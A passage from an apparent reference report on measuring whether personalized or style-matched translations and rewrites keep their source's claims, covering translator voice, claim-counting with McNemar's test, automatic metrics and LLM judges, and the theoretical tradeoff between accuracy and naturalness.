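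In 36 places, Oeser kept a wording from DeepL that was less typical of him than his 1998 version. In 38 places, he replaced DeepL's wording with something more typical, and 21 of these changes restored what he had written in 1998. Examples of the three habits therefore fell by a third, from 57 in the old version (the 36 he lost and the 21 he restored) to 38 in the edited text.

Some of what he lost had little to do with content, as when he kept DeepL's ordinary word for moonlight, *Mondlicht*, where he had once written the more poetic *Mondenschein*. He did correct mistakes, such as DeepL's translation of Fitzgerald's "I rather like Rachael", which had the speaker liking her better than someone else. So an editor can make a machine's draft faithful to the author and still lose some of his own voice.

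The drop of a third is a rough figure from one chapter by one translator. Kenny and Winters picked the chapter because the 1998 version was especially rich in Oeser's typical features, so a fresh translation might also have contained fewer of them. Twenty years had also passed, and Oeser thought this had affected his work.

A real commission gave a more favourable result. Oeser based his published translation of Christopher Isherwood's *The World in the Evening* on a DeepL draft, but he revised it so heavily that he called the process "painstaking retranslation". DeepL always used *warum* for "why", and Oeser changed it to the less common *weshalb* 19 times. That is a rate of about 18 per 100,000 words, compared with 24 in twelve of his other recent translations and 7 in novels and other prose by German authors. Oeser calls the word one of his quirks. It makes him easy to recognize without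 changing Isherwood's content, since both words mean "why".

### Four voices in a personalized output

In Counterpoint (2020), a magazine for literary translators, Oeser asks whether such an edited text is the work of the machine, the translator or both. A personalized language model complicates the question because its output can carry four voices. The author's voice comes from the source. The model's default voice is how it writes when nobody has asked for a style. Taivalkoski-Shilov (2019) likewise holds, in *Ethical issues regarding machine(-assisted) translation of literary texts*, that each machine translation system has a voice. An imitated person's voice comes from sample texts or training, and the user's voice from the instructions. When users paste in their own emails, they are also the person the model imitates.

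Suppose a user wants a short, confident version of the medical note ("The drug may reduce relapses in adults under 60; two trials disagreed") and pastes in some newspaper columns as a model of style. The output reads, "Good news, friends. This promising drug cuts relapses in adults under 60. Two trials disagreed." An evaluator could trace its parts as follows:

| Part of the output | Probable voice | Evidence |
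|---|---|---|
| The age limit and the two trials | The author's | Both are in the source |
| "promising" | The model's default | The plain rewrite has it too |
| "Good news, friends" | The columnist's | It disappears when the columns do |
| Short sentences and "cuts" | The user's | They disappear when the instruction does |

These checks correspond to Baker's attempt to rule out other causes. They are easier to carry out on a model because an evaluator can run the same source with the columns, the instruction or both removed, whereas Peter Bush cannot translate the same novel again without his habits. The evaluator has to repeat the checks with many sources, since a model may word its answer differently each time. Some changes will also have more than one cause. If the columnist never hedges either, "cuts" may remain when the evaluator removes only the instruction or only the columns.

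Three of the voices changed the note's content. The plain rewrite already contains "promising", so only "Good news" and "cuts" count as changes added by personalization.

### When a consistent habit changes the content

A change can be typical of a translator and still be unfaithful. None of Saldanha's conditions requires a translator to preserve content, so one who always softens insults could meet all of them. If two sisters tease each other in a comedy, that translator might turn "you stupid cow" into "you silly goose", and the audience would still understand that the sisters are fond of each other. In a witness statement about harassment, the same substitution would make the accused seem less hostile and weaken the witness's evidence.

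Translators can bring in their own opinions along with their style. Yorgos Himonas, who translated *Hamlet* into Greek, considered its style pompous and outdated and replaced it with his own laconic one. Saldanha recounts that he also imposed his own views on art and life on Hamlet's voice. Modern audiences may well have preferred the shorter lines, but that would not justify changing what Hamlet thinks.

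Other habits affect the meaning of only a few sentences. *Weshalb* can usually replace *warum* without altering a claim, but the effect of italics is harder to predict. In *Emphatic Italics in English Translations*, Saldanha argues that italics often mark which word a speaker would stress. They can preserve emphasis that the original expressed in another way, or add emphasis that it lacked. For example, "The drug *may* reduce relapses" sounds more doubtful than the same sentence without italics.

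The same applies when a model imitates a user's habits. Someone who never writes "may" in emails about their own work is expressing their own certainty, which may be justified. If a model copies that habit when rewriting the medical note, it makes the doctor sound certain when the doctor had doubts. The habit would change nothing in a source without hedges, so an evaluator who tested only such sources would wrongly conclude that the imitation was safe.

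## How can faithfulness be measured when the style is meant to change?

An evaluator needs sources that contain hedges, qualified claims and opinions, and a way to tally what happens to each claim. Ready-made scores are of limited help because most measure how similar two texts are, and a styled output is supposed to differ from its source. A score that drops whenever the wording changes will be lower for faithful rewrites as well as careless ones.

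### Counting the claims that change

The following procedure is this reference's own construction, not an established test. It turns the norms of translation into steps that a person can carry out, or a model whose work a person checks:

1. List the claims in the source before looking at any output. For each claim, note how certain the source sounds and what attitude it attributes to whom.
2. Declare the permitted shifts, meaning the changes that the text's purpose and readers allow.
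3. Compare each claim with the styled output, which may contradict it, omit it, add something to it, or change its certainty or attitude.
4. Do the same for the plain rewrite, preferably without knowing which output is which.
5. Subtract the plain rewrite's share of changed claims from the styled output's to get the added change.

The medical note ("The drug may reduce relapses in adults under 60; two trials disagreed") contains three claims: the drug may reduce relapses, the finding applies to adults under 60, and two trials disagreed. "The drug cuts relapses" makes the first more certain and omits the other two. Another evaluator might treat the age limit as part of the first claim and list only two claims. Either list works if the evaluator uses it for both outputs.

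Some additions match no claim on the list. The word "promising" modifies the claim about relapses, but "Ask your doctor about it today" matches nothing in the note. The evaluator should count such sentences separately and again subtract the plain rewrite's count from the styled output's.

Suppose that 40 notes contain 200 claims, and that a model rewrites each note once plainly and once in a user's style. The results (all invented) are as follows:

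| | Plain rewrite keeps the claim | Plain rewrite changes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Styled output keeps the claim | 150 | 6 |
| Styled output changes the claim | 30 | 14 |

The styled outputs change 44 of the 200 claims (22%) and the plain rewrites change 20 (10%), so the added change is 12 percentage points. The 14 claims that change in both versions cancel out, so the same figure follows from the 30 that change only in the styled outputs and the 6 that change only in the plain rewrites: (30 − 6) / 200 = 12%.

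McNemar's test estimates whether a difference of this size could be chance. It uses only the claims that changed in one version but not the other. If the style request had no effect, such a claim would be equally likely to have changed in either version. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 6, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 24² / 36 = 16.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of at least 16 less than one time in 10,000. Jangra and colleagues used the same test to compare metrics, since two metrics applied to the same texts also produce paired decisions.

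The test assumes the claims are independent, which they aren't quite. A model that drops one hedge in a note will probably drop the next one too. A safer method is to draw 40 notes at random from the set of 40, allowing repeats, recalculate the added change, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true figure.

The evaluator should report each kind of change as well as the total, because a request for confident prose might cause more changes of certainty but fewer omissions, which could offset each other. The evaluator should also check whether the style changed, because a model that ignores the request will have an added change of about zero. This is hard to check automatically. When Jangra and colleagues tested whether metrics could pick the personalized text out of two written by a model, the best judge, GPT-4.1, was right 68% of the time,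 compared with 50% for guessing.

### Scoring a line from *Pinocchio*

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025) includes five English versions of a line from Carlo Collodi's *Pinocchio*: "Sarà l'effetto dell'acqua del mare. Il mare ne fa di questi scherzi." Pinocchio is explaining to the man who bought him as a donkey why he went into the sea as a donkey and came out as a puppet.

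"Sarà" is the future tense of "to be", but Italian also uses the future for guesses about the present. "Sarà stanco", for instance, can mean "He must be tired". "Scherzi" are jokes or pranks. In this line, Pinocchio guesses that sea water caused the change and adds, with some amusement, that the sea often plays pranks of this kind.

| Translator | First sentence | Certainty | Second sentence | Attitude |
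|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | "The salt water must have done it." | Kept | "The sea plays funny tricks." | Kept |
| Human 2 | "It must have been the effect of sea-water." | Kept | "The sea makes extraordinary changes." | Changed |
| Gemma 2 2B | "It will be the effect of the sea water." | Changed | "The sea makes of these jokes." | Kept |
| Gemma 2 9B | "It will be the effect of the sea water." | Changed | "The sea plays these tricks." | Kept |
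| Llama 3.1 8B | "It will be the effect of the sea water." | Changed | "The sea does things like this." | Changed |

Both human translators use "must have", which keeps the inference. All three models use "will be", which turns a guess about something that has already happened into a prediction. English speakers sometimes use "will" for a guess ("That'll be the postman"), so a lenient evaluator might accept it.

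"Extraordinary changes" loses the joke, because Pinocchio sounds impressed by the sea, while in Italian he is being cheeky about it. The smallest model's "makes of these jokes" is broken English, but it keeps the joke and so is faithful on that point. Replacing "sea water" with "salt water" is a permitted shift because the next sentence names the sea.

Nobody asked the models for a style here, so their versions are plain rewrites. Suppose someone asks Gemma 2 9B to imitate the second human translator. If it writes "It will be" again, that error cancels out. If it replaces "plays these tricks" with "makes extraordinary changes", the lost joke counts as added change, even though the model copied that wording from a professional.

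### What automatic scores detect and miss

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. The simplest scores count the words that the output shares with a reference text. BLEU, the most common of these, calculates the fraction of the output's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the results.

Scoring the *Pinocchio* line by word overlap ranks Gemma 2 2B's version, which is ungrammatical and has the wrong tense, above the first human translation, which changes no claims. With the second human translation as the reference, 9 of the 15 words in Gemma's version match (60%), as do 5 of its 13 pairs of neighbouring words (38%). In the first human translation, 7 of 12 words match (58%), but only 2 of 10 pairs do (20%).

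When the source and output are in the same language, researchers can also measure overlap with the source, but a model can then get a perfect score by copying it. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings of 640 sentences that eight systems had rewritten from informal to formal English or the reverse. Rewrites by people had a BLEU score of 0.29 against their sources, compared with 0.61 for the system that raters scored highest for content. Measured by word overlap, reviews whose sentiment had been reversed also looked closer to their sources than formal and informal versions of the same sentence did to each other, because turning "I like this screen" into "I hate this screen" replaces a single word.

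Measures based on embeddings can recognize "lower" as a near match for "reduce". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, and those with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists *u* and *v* as *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words in context, and Word Mover's Distance measures how far the words of one text would have to move in embedding space to match those of the other. These measures are poorly suited to detecting small words that greatly change a claim, such as "may". "The drug may reduce relapses" and "The drug reduces relapses" are likely to have close embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

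An entailment test uses a model to estimate whether one text follows from another. The output has added nothing if the source entails everything in it, and has omitted nothing if it entails everything in the source. "The drug cuts relapses" fails in the first direction because "may reduce" doesn't imply "cuts", and in the second because the trials are missing. The test is good at detecting contradictions, omissions and additions, but a lost joke is harder to detect this way. It also counts permitted omissions as failures unless the evaluator removes those claims beforehand. QuestEval, a related metric, generates questions and compares the answers in the source with those in the output, so it detects a change only if one of its questions covers it. Belem and colleagues built a separate metric for certainty alone.

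COMET is a family of trained metrics that predict how people would rate a translation. Most versions take the source, the output and a reference translation, but COMET-KIWI doesn't use a reference. Each version combines fluency and accuracy into one score for overall quality, which doesn't show which claim changed. A clumsy but faithful phrase may lower the score more than a smooth but unfaithful one. Scalena and colleagues use the imitated translator's own version as the reference for COMET, so a model can score higher by reproducing that translator's departures from the source along with the style.

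An LLM judge is more flexible, since the evaluator can put any definition of content into the prompt, including the kinds of change listed above. But if the definition is bad, the judge can follow it correctly and still give a misleading score. *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the judge rates content preservation on a scale from "completely different topic" to "identical topic". A rewrite that changes "Overall, it was horrible" to "Overall, it was great" gets the top score of 1.0, which is correct on that scale because the topic is the same.

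A judge may also react to the style when it is supposed to rate the content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests judges on research ideas written in different styles. Two annotators checked whether the research question, mechanism, method and contribution stayed the same in 320 pairs of an idea and its rewrite. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can use pairs like these to check that it gives both versions the same content score when people agree that the content is unchanged.

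### How closely the scores agree with people

Researchers test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For a long time they often skipped this step. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on style transfer in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023). Of these, 66 measured content automatically. They used 35 different metrics, only 15 of which had ever been compared with human ratings. For BLEU, some comparisons found high correlations and others found low ones.

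Early LLM judges were not clearly better than older metrics at measuring whether a rewrite preserved content. Ostheimer and colleagues tested InstructGPT on 732 sentences from three older systems that reversed the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Its content scores had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. InstructGPT did better than the older metrics on style and much better on fluency. Lai, Toral and Nissim (2023) found in *Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's correlations were also competitive with those of existing metrics.

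The gap between judging style and judging content was even wider in a study two years later. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on sentiment reversal in English, Hindi and Bengali, and on removing toxic language in English and Hindi. For English sentiment, GPT-4's ratings of whether the style had changed correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. Its content ratings correlated at only 0.42, below cosine similarity at 0.54. For toxic English, GPT-4 was the better content metric, at 0.46 against 0.28 for cosine similarity, so these results don't show which metric would judge content better on a new task.

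Surprisingly, cosine similarity does as well as a judge that knows which style the user requested. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) suspected that the test data was the reason. They reasoned that in most datasets the good rewrites happen to stay closer to the source than the bad ones, so a metric that measures only similarity to the source appears to measure whether the content was preserved.

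They built a test set of 500 samples in which staying close to the source's wording does not mean keeping its content. For each source sentence, one rewrite changes the style a lot but is meant to keep the content. The other stays closer to the original wording but contains a planted error, which is a swapped, missing or invented detail. One source reads, "President of China lunches with Brazilian President." In the rewrite with the error, he "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". Three people rated every sample, and their ratings of content agreed well.

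On existing outputs from style-transfer systems, BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3 70B used as a judge. On the new test set, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.11 and the judge's rose to 0.82. BLEU's correlation was negative, so outputs with higher BLEU scores tended to get lower human ratings for content.

These numbers probably exaggerate the difference, because Pauli and colleagues designed the test set so that closeness to the source would be misleading. GPT-4o-mini also wrote 400 of the 500 samples, and its errors may be easier to spot than a missing hedge such as "may". Still, evaluators of personalized style face a similar problem, because the outputs that best match the style may be the furthest from the source's wording.

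*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, October 2026) is the study closest to style personalization. Models rewrote texts in ten languages to match the style of a sample, and three people rated each rewrite. The study then compared 32 metrics with those ratings. One of the ratings, "factual accuracy", measures agreement with the source, which this report calls faithfulness. The best LLM judges reached a correlation of about 0.50 with that rating. Edit distance, which counts how many characters differ, reached 0.41, as did the embedding model LaBSE.

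| Metric | Ostheimer and colleagues | Mukherjee and colleagues, English sentiment | Pauli and colleagues, existing outputs | Pauli and colleagues, planted errors | Jangra and de Wynter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.57 | −0.17 | – |
| Embedding cosine | – | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore | – | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.11 | – |
| LLM judge | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.82 | about 0.50 |

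The columns differ in their texts, raters, judges and type of correlation, so only the order within a column means much.

The judges were considerably better at detecting content that had leaked in from the style sample, with correlations of up to 0.76. When one of two rewrites was clearly less faithful, their choice also nearly always agreed with people's, though even edit distance was usually right on these pairs. An automatic score can therefore find bad failures, but it is much less dependable for small changes, such as a single lost hedge.

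Part of the difficulty is that raters found few errors. In Bengali, Korean, French and English, between 84% and 94% of the rewrites got the best possible rating for faithfulness and leakage, and a correlation is hard to interpret when nearly all the ratings are the same. Jangra and de Wynter therefore propose another measure. They first train a small model to predict the human rating from a metric's score, then calculate

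Ψ = (MAE₀ − MAEₘ) / (MAE₀ − MAE_H).

MAE is the average size of the prediction error. MAE₀ is the error of a predictor that always guesses the average rating, MAEₘ is the metric's error, and MAE_H is the error of a human rater predicting the other two raters' scores. A Ψ of 0 means the metric is no better than guessing the average, and a Ψ of 1 means it is as good as a human rater. For faithfulness, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a Ψ of 0.43, edit distance 0.36 and LaBSE 0.35. Edit distance and LaBSE take less compute and come close to the judge, but only after calibration on human ratings in each language.

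That study tests the metrics, but all its rewrites were in a requested style. Without plain rewrites for comparison, it can't show how much change the style request added. Its scale also measures made-up content, so it may miss a caveat that the model dropped. For now, it makes sense to have a judge check every claim, and have people check the ones it flags and a random sample of those it passes. The sample lets the evaluator estimate how many changes the judge missed.

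### Should a score excuse the changes a user asked for?

Pauli and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a content score must depend on the requested style. They reason that a similarity score is calculated without the request, so it can't distinguish a change of style from an error and will fall as the style shift grows.

An older solution was to mask the style words before comparing two sentences. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) reports that this brought Word Mover's Distance closer to human ratings on average. With "horrible" and "great" masked, the two reviews from the earlier example are identical. This works for sentiment if one accepts that sentiment is style. But if the list of style words included "may", masking would hide the change that matters in the medical note.

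Pauli and colleagues' own metric needs no word list. A language model sees the source and estimates how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of the output is under three instructions: rewrite the sentence in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The metric keeps the highest of the three probabilities and averages the logarithms over the *n* tokens:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*p*_style, *p*_paraphrase, *p*_repeat).

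A token lowers the score only if it is improbable under all three instructions. If "enjoys" has a probability of 0.2 as part of a positive rewrite, it contributes log 0.2, or about −1.6. If "lady" has a probability of 0.001 under every instruction, it contributes about −6.9 and pulls the average down. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the metric's correlation with human ratings on the new test set was 0.57, well below the large judge's but above every similarity score's. However, the correlation was close to zero for sentiment.

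The argument is right about similarity scores, but a conditional score measures less than a reader of the text may want to know. The version of the lunch headline that was meant to preserve the content calls the two men "Great Presidents" and says they "strengthen important ties over lunch". The request for a positive headline explains the praise. But the source contains nothing about ties, and someone who reads only the new headline will believe that the lunch achieved something.

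Style personalization makes this worse because the requests are often vague. If a user asks for confident prose, "cuts" is a probable word in the rewritten note, so a conditional score likely won't penalize it. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the model followed the request, but it doesn't help the patient.

Added change includes such cases because the plain rewrite is made without a request that could justify them. The evaluator can then separate the changes that the request called for from those it didn't. Of the 12 points in the invented example, 5 might come from claims that became more certain because the user wanted confidence, and 7 from omissions that nobody wanted. The user could reduce the 5 points by rewording the request, but the other 7 are the model's fault.

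### Reference translations follow norms too

Anyone who scores a translation against a reference is judging it by the norms of whoever wrote the reference. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) show this in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* with social media posts, whose slang, typos and emojis translators can handle in many ways. They compared the guidelines behind four sets of reference translations and drew up a list of twelve features, such as spelling mistakes, stretched words and swearing, and five ways to handle them: normalize, copy, transfer to an equivalent, omit or censor.

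All four sets correct spelling and grammar, but they treat expressive features differently. The translators of PFSMB, a French–English set, kept repeated letters, so that "ouiii" became "yesss". The translators of RoCS-MT, an English–French set, worked from posts that had first been rewritten in standard English. Some of the differences are due to purpose. FooTweets, a set of football tweets, was meant for sentiment analysis, so its makers took care to keep the tone. These guidelines are an example of declared permitted shifts, and in Toury's terms they are written textual-linguistic norms.

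Nishimwe and colleagues then gave three language models the guidelines of each set in turn. They could interpret only Gemma 2 9B's results, because one of the other models often refused to translate offensive posts and the other largely ignored the guidelines. On a French–English set called MMTC, each of the four guidelines raised Gemma's COMET score, by up to about 9 points out of 100, mainly because they all require keeping usernames, which Gemma tends to drop. On RoCS-MT, the guidelines of the three less standardizing sets lowered Gemma's score, because its references are in tidy French.

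An informal translation can therefore score worse against a formal reference without changing a single claim, so a user who prefers informal prose would seem to be getting worse translations. Scores from COMET-KIWI, which uses no reference, varied much less, though most of its lowest scores still went to the least standard outputs. When style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using a metric without references or several references in different styles. When it does, they suggest having an LLM judge compare outputs with references, using the same guidelines as the translating model.

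The score can also rise while an error remains. In one post, someone begs a man called Thomas, in badly misspelled French, to leave Nabila: "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila". "Stoplé" is a misspelling of "s'il te plaît" ("please"). Gemma translated "Thomas stoplé" as "Thomas stopped" both with and without the guidelines, yet the COMET score rose from 63.0 to 68.3 with the guidelines. A claim-by-claim check would find the plea missing from both translations and record no additional change in meaning from the guidelines.

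## Does a closer match to a style have to cost accuracy?

Counting changed claims shows how often a styled output departs from its source, but not whether a better model could have avoided the changes. If some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, users who want a closer match to a style have to accept it. Otherwise, developers can fix the errors.

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, answer a closely related question about translation. They prove that the best accuracy a translation system can reach never goes up as its output becomes more like ordinary writing in the target language, and they argue that in practice it nearly always goes down. Their proof extends a 2018 result by Blau and Michaeli about reconstructing data such as images.

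### Accuracy and naturalness as numbers

A translation system *Q* gives each possible translation *y* of a source *x* some probability. A distortion Δ measures how far the translation departs in meaning from the source, from a reference translation *y*ʳ, or from both. Accuracy is the negative of the average distortion:

*A*(*Q*) = −E[Δ(*x*, *y*ʳ, *y*)].

Naturalness doesn't involve the source at all. Imagine collecting everything the system writes, for many different sources, into one large pile. *Q*ᵧ is the distribution of texts in that pile, and *R* is the distribution of texts in a reference corpus written in the target language. Naturalness is the negative of the distance *D* between the two:

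*N*(*Q*) = −*D*(*Q*ᵧ, *R*).

A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its collection of outputs from the corpus. The researcher chooses the corpus, which might, for example, contain only legal texts or leave out swear words. Flamich and colleagues advise against using translations because they often carry traces of the source language.

A system can be perfectly natural and still useless, since it could ignore its source and output random sentences from the corpus. The interesting quantity is therefore the best accuracy available to any system whose naturalness is at least *N*:

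*A*(*N*) = max *A*(*Q*), subject to −*D*(*Q*ᵧ, *R*) ≥ *N*.

### Why the best accuracy cannot rise

Raising *N* rules out some systems and adds none. The best of the remaining systems can't be more accurate than the best of the larger group, so *A*(*N*) stays level or falls.

The curve is also concave if *D* is convex in its first argument, as many common distances are. If a coin flip decides which of two systems translates each sentence, the accuracy of this mixture is the average of the two systems' accuracies. Because *D* is convex, the mixture's naturalness is at least the average of theirs. The curve therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so each equal step towards naturalness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the step before.

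None of this proves that the curve falls at all, so Flamich and colleagues argue for that separately. The most accurate system produces some distribution of texts, and it is perfectly natural only if that distribution matches the corpus exactly. They hold that what counts as natural German shouldn't depend on which language a text was translated from, so an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. They expect the tradeoff to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and greater between German and Japanese.

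This argument is strongest when there is only one most accurate system. COMET gives nearly every translation a slightly different score, so one system usually scores highest. A count of changed claims gives "may reduce" and "may lower" the same perfect score. Many systems then tie for first place, and if even one of them matches the corpus, matching its style doesn't require any loss of accuracy.

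### The "Lehrerin" example

Flamich and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that detail but sounds odd.

With some invented numbers, this case can be solved exactly. Half of the source sentences are "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" and half are "Mein Lehrer ist nett", which uses the masculine word. Every sentence in the reference corpus is "My teacher is nice". Dropping "female" when translating a "Lehrerin" sentence carries a penalty of 1, and for simplicity "My teacher is nice" counts as a perfect translation of the "Lehrer" sentence.

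Let *D* be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions' probabilities:

*D* = ½ Σ |*Q*ᵧ(*y*) − *R*(*y*)|.

If the system writes "female" in a share *q* of the "Lehrerin" sentences, the word appears in *q*/2 of all the system's outputs and in none of the corpus. The distance is then *q*/2, and the expected loss is (1 − *q*)/2.

| Share of "Lehrerin" sentences that keep "female" | Distance *D* from the corpus | Expected loss |
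|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All | 1/2 | 0 |

The lowest expected loss is therefore 1/2 − *D* for any *D* between 0 and 1/2, because at distance *D* at most a share *D* of the outputs can contain a word that the corpus never uses. The outputs for the remaining "Lehrerin" sentences, at least 1/2 − *D* of all the sources, must omit that word. In the notation above, *A*(*N*) = −1/2 − *N* for *N* between −1/2 and 0. Below −1/2, *A*(*N*) stays at zero, since a system that is already perfectly accurate gains nothing from sounding less natural.

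How much accuracy a system must give up to match a style depends on the corpus. If one in ten of the corpus's sentences said "My female teacher is nice", a perfectly natural system could include "female" when translating a fifth of the "Lehrerin" sentences, and its loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If half of the corpus's sentences said it, the perfectly accurate system would also be perfectly natural.

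### One person's writing as the reference corpus

Flamich and colleagues don't discuss individual users, so applying their theorem to personalization is our inference. The researcher can choose any corpus as *R*, so *R* can be one user's own texts. "Naturalness" then means how closely the model's outputs, taken together, match that person's writing.

Suppose that half of the findings a model has to rewrite contain a hedge such as "may", and that the user's emails never do. The arithmetic is the same as before, with "may" in place of "female". To match the emails perfectly, the model has to remove the hedge from every hedged finding. If it keeps all the hedges, its distance from the emails is 1/2.

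However, the emails also have a subject matter, so if *D* compares whole texts, a perfect match would have to be about the user's holidays and meetings, whatever the source was about. *D* should therefore compare only features of style, such as sentence length or the share of sentences with a hedge. The curve still can't rise, since the proof works for any measure of distance. But the argument from coincidence no longer applies, because very different texts can have the same sentence lengths.

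Whether a closer match reduces accuracy therefore depends on which feature of the style is being matched. If the user never writes sentences of more than six words, the medical note can still make all three claims: "The drug may reduce relapses. The finding covers adults under 60. Two trials disagreed." If the user never hedges, it is harder to stay accurate, unless they have another way of expressing doubt, such as "The evidence is thin."

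The theorem also applies to all of a system's outputs together, and Flamich and colleagues point out that it does not measure how natural a single sentence is. In the invented case, someone who only translates "Mein Lehrer ist nett" loses nothing. Similarly, a user may get many rewrites that are faithful and entirely in their style, while all of the loss occurs in rewrites of the few sources that contain a hedge.

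The curve *A*(*N*) describes the best possible system. A real system may lie well below it, and could then become more accurate and closer to the style at the same time.

### How close are real systems to the limit?

Researchers have looked for the conflict in existing translations, though mostly with general fluency in place of one person's style. (Experiments that vary the strength of a chosen translator's style come later.) Flamich and colleagues used WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual machine translation competition. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence. For each sentence, they picked the translation with the highest value of

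accuracy + *β* × (average log probability per token),

where a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, supplied the probabilities and chrF (an overlap metric) or COMET the accuracy. Increasing *β* gives naturalness more weight.

The resulting curve fell and was concave, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence, because the selection method guarantees that shape. Raising *β* either leaves a translation unchanged or replaces it with one that is more predictable and no more accurate. The curve also makes the limit look better than it is, a limitation acknowledged in the study, because the method picks the best translation separately for each sentence.

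The competing systems all lay below this curve, and the ones that people rated best were closest to it. For three language pairs, professional raters had marked and classified the errors in each translation. Flamich and colleagues divided these into accuracy errors, such as omissions, and fluency errors, such as awkward phrasing. Weaker systems with fewer errors of one kind tended to have fewer of the other. Among the strongest systems, fewer errors of one kind tended to mean more of the other, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. For example, Unbabel's system, which had clearly been optimized for the COMET metric, led the automatic rankings. The raters found it accurate but less fluent, and they judged other systems better overall.

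The reversal among the best systems comes partly from how they were selected. If no system in a group is beaten on both accuracy and fluency, the more accurate of any two must be the less fluent. Comparing every pair of systems is more informative, and Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers. Their counts add up to 463 pairs across five test sets from 2023 and 2024. In 330 of these pairs (71%), one system was both more accurate and more fluent than the other. Most of the differences between systems in the competition were therefore in overall quality, not trade-offs between accuracy and fluency.

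Revising a draft gives a similar result. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, asked models to translate literary texts and then improve their own translations. Professional translators scored both versions for seven language pairs, with the following changes on a 100-point scale:

| Model | Accuracy of the draft | Change in accuracy | Change in fluency | Change in style and terminology |
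|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.8 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.8 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

The model with the least accurate drafts improved on every measure, while the other three improved in style but lost a little accuracy, as expected if the stronger models were closer to the curve. These losses are small, though, and a side-by-side comparison of DeepSeek's drafts and revisions did not confirm them. Translators preferred the revision for accuracy in 50% of passages and the draft in 16%. Nearly all of this advantage came from Spanish, and the German results were almost even.

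According to an automatic judge, the accuracy of DeepSeek, one of the stronger models, fell by 3.8 points when it polished a draft without seeing the source, compared with 0.2 points when it could see it. Its fluency rose by 2.0 points without the source and 2.6 with it, so the extra errors brought no extra fluency. When it was told to correct accuracy errors, both scores rose by at least a point.

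### Why sentences and corpora can give opposite results

Whether accuracy and fluency seem to conflict also depends on what researchers compare. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, compared different translations of the same sentence. Three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book" received these ratings, out of 25:

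| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

"Gab" means "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The third version has the right verb, but in a past tense that Germans mostly use in formal writing. None of these three versions is best in both accuracy and style.

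A harder sentence might have translations that score between 13 and 15 on both scales. Within each sentence, the more accurate translations can still be the less fluent ones. But when the translations of both sentences are pooled, high accuracy goes with high fluency, because the easy sentence's translations score high on both and the hard one's score low on both. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

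Lim and colleagues studied 11,219 sentences or short passages from WMT, each with about ten machine translations. For most source texts, human ratings of accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated across the translations. Across the whole collection, the correlation was positive (0.39). In a second collection, translated by people learning to translate between English and Russian, the correlation was also negative for most source texts, but close to zero overall (−0.09).

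They also measured both qualities with a translation model's probabilities. Here *p*(*x*|*y*), the probability of recovering the source from the translation, stands for accuracy, and *p*(*y*) for fluency. By Bayes' rule,

log *p*(*x*|*y*) + log *p*(*y*) = log *p*(*y*|*x*) + log *p*(*x*).

For a given source, *p*(*x*) is fixed. Good translations also have about the same *p*(*y*|*x*), so among them the sum on the left is roughly constant, and one term has to fall when the other rises. The conflict therefore follows partly from these definitions. This is not true of the human ratings in the same way, so they are better evidence. The sentences with a sharp trade-off in the model's probabilities were also not the ones with a sharp trade-off in the ratings.

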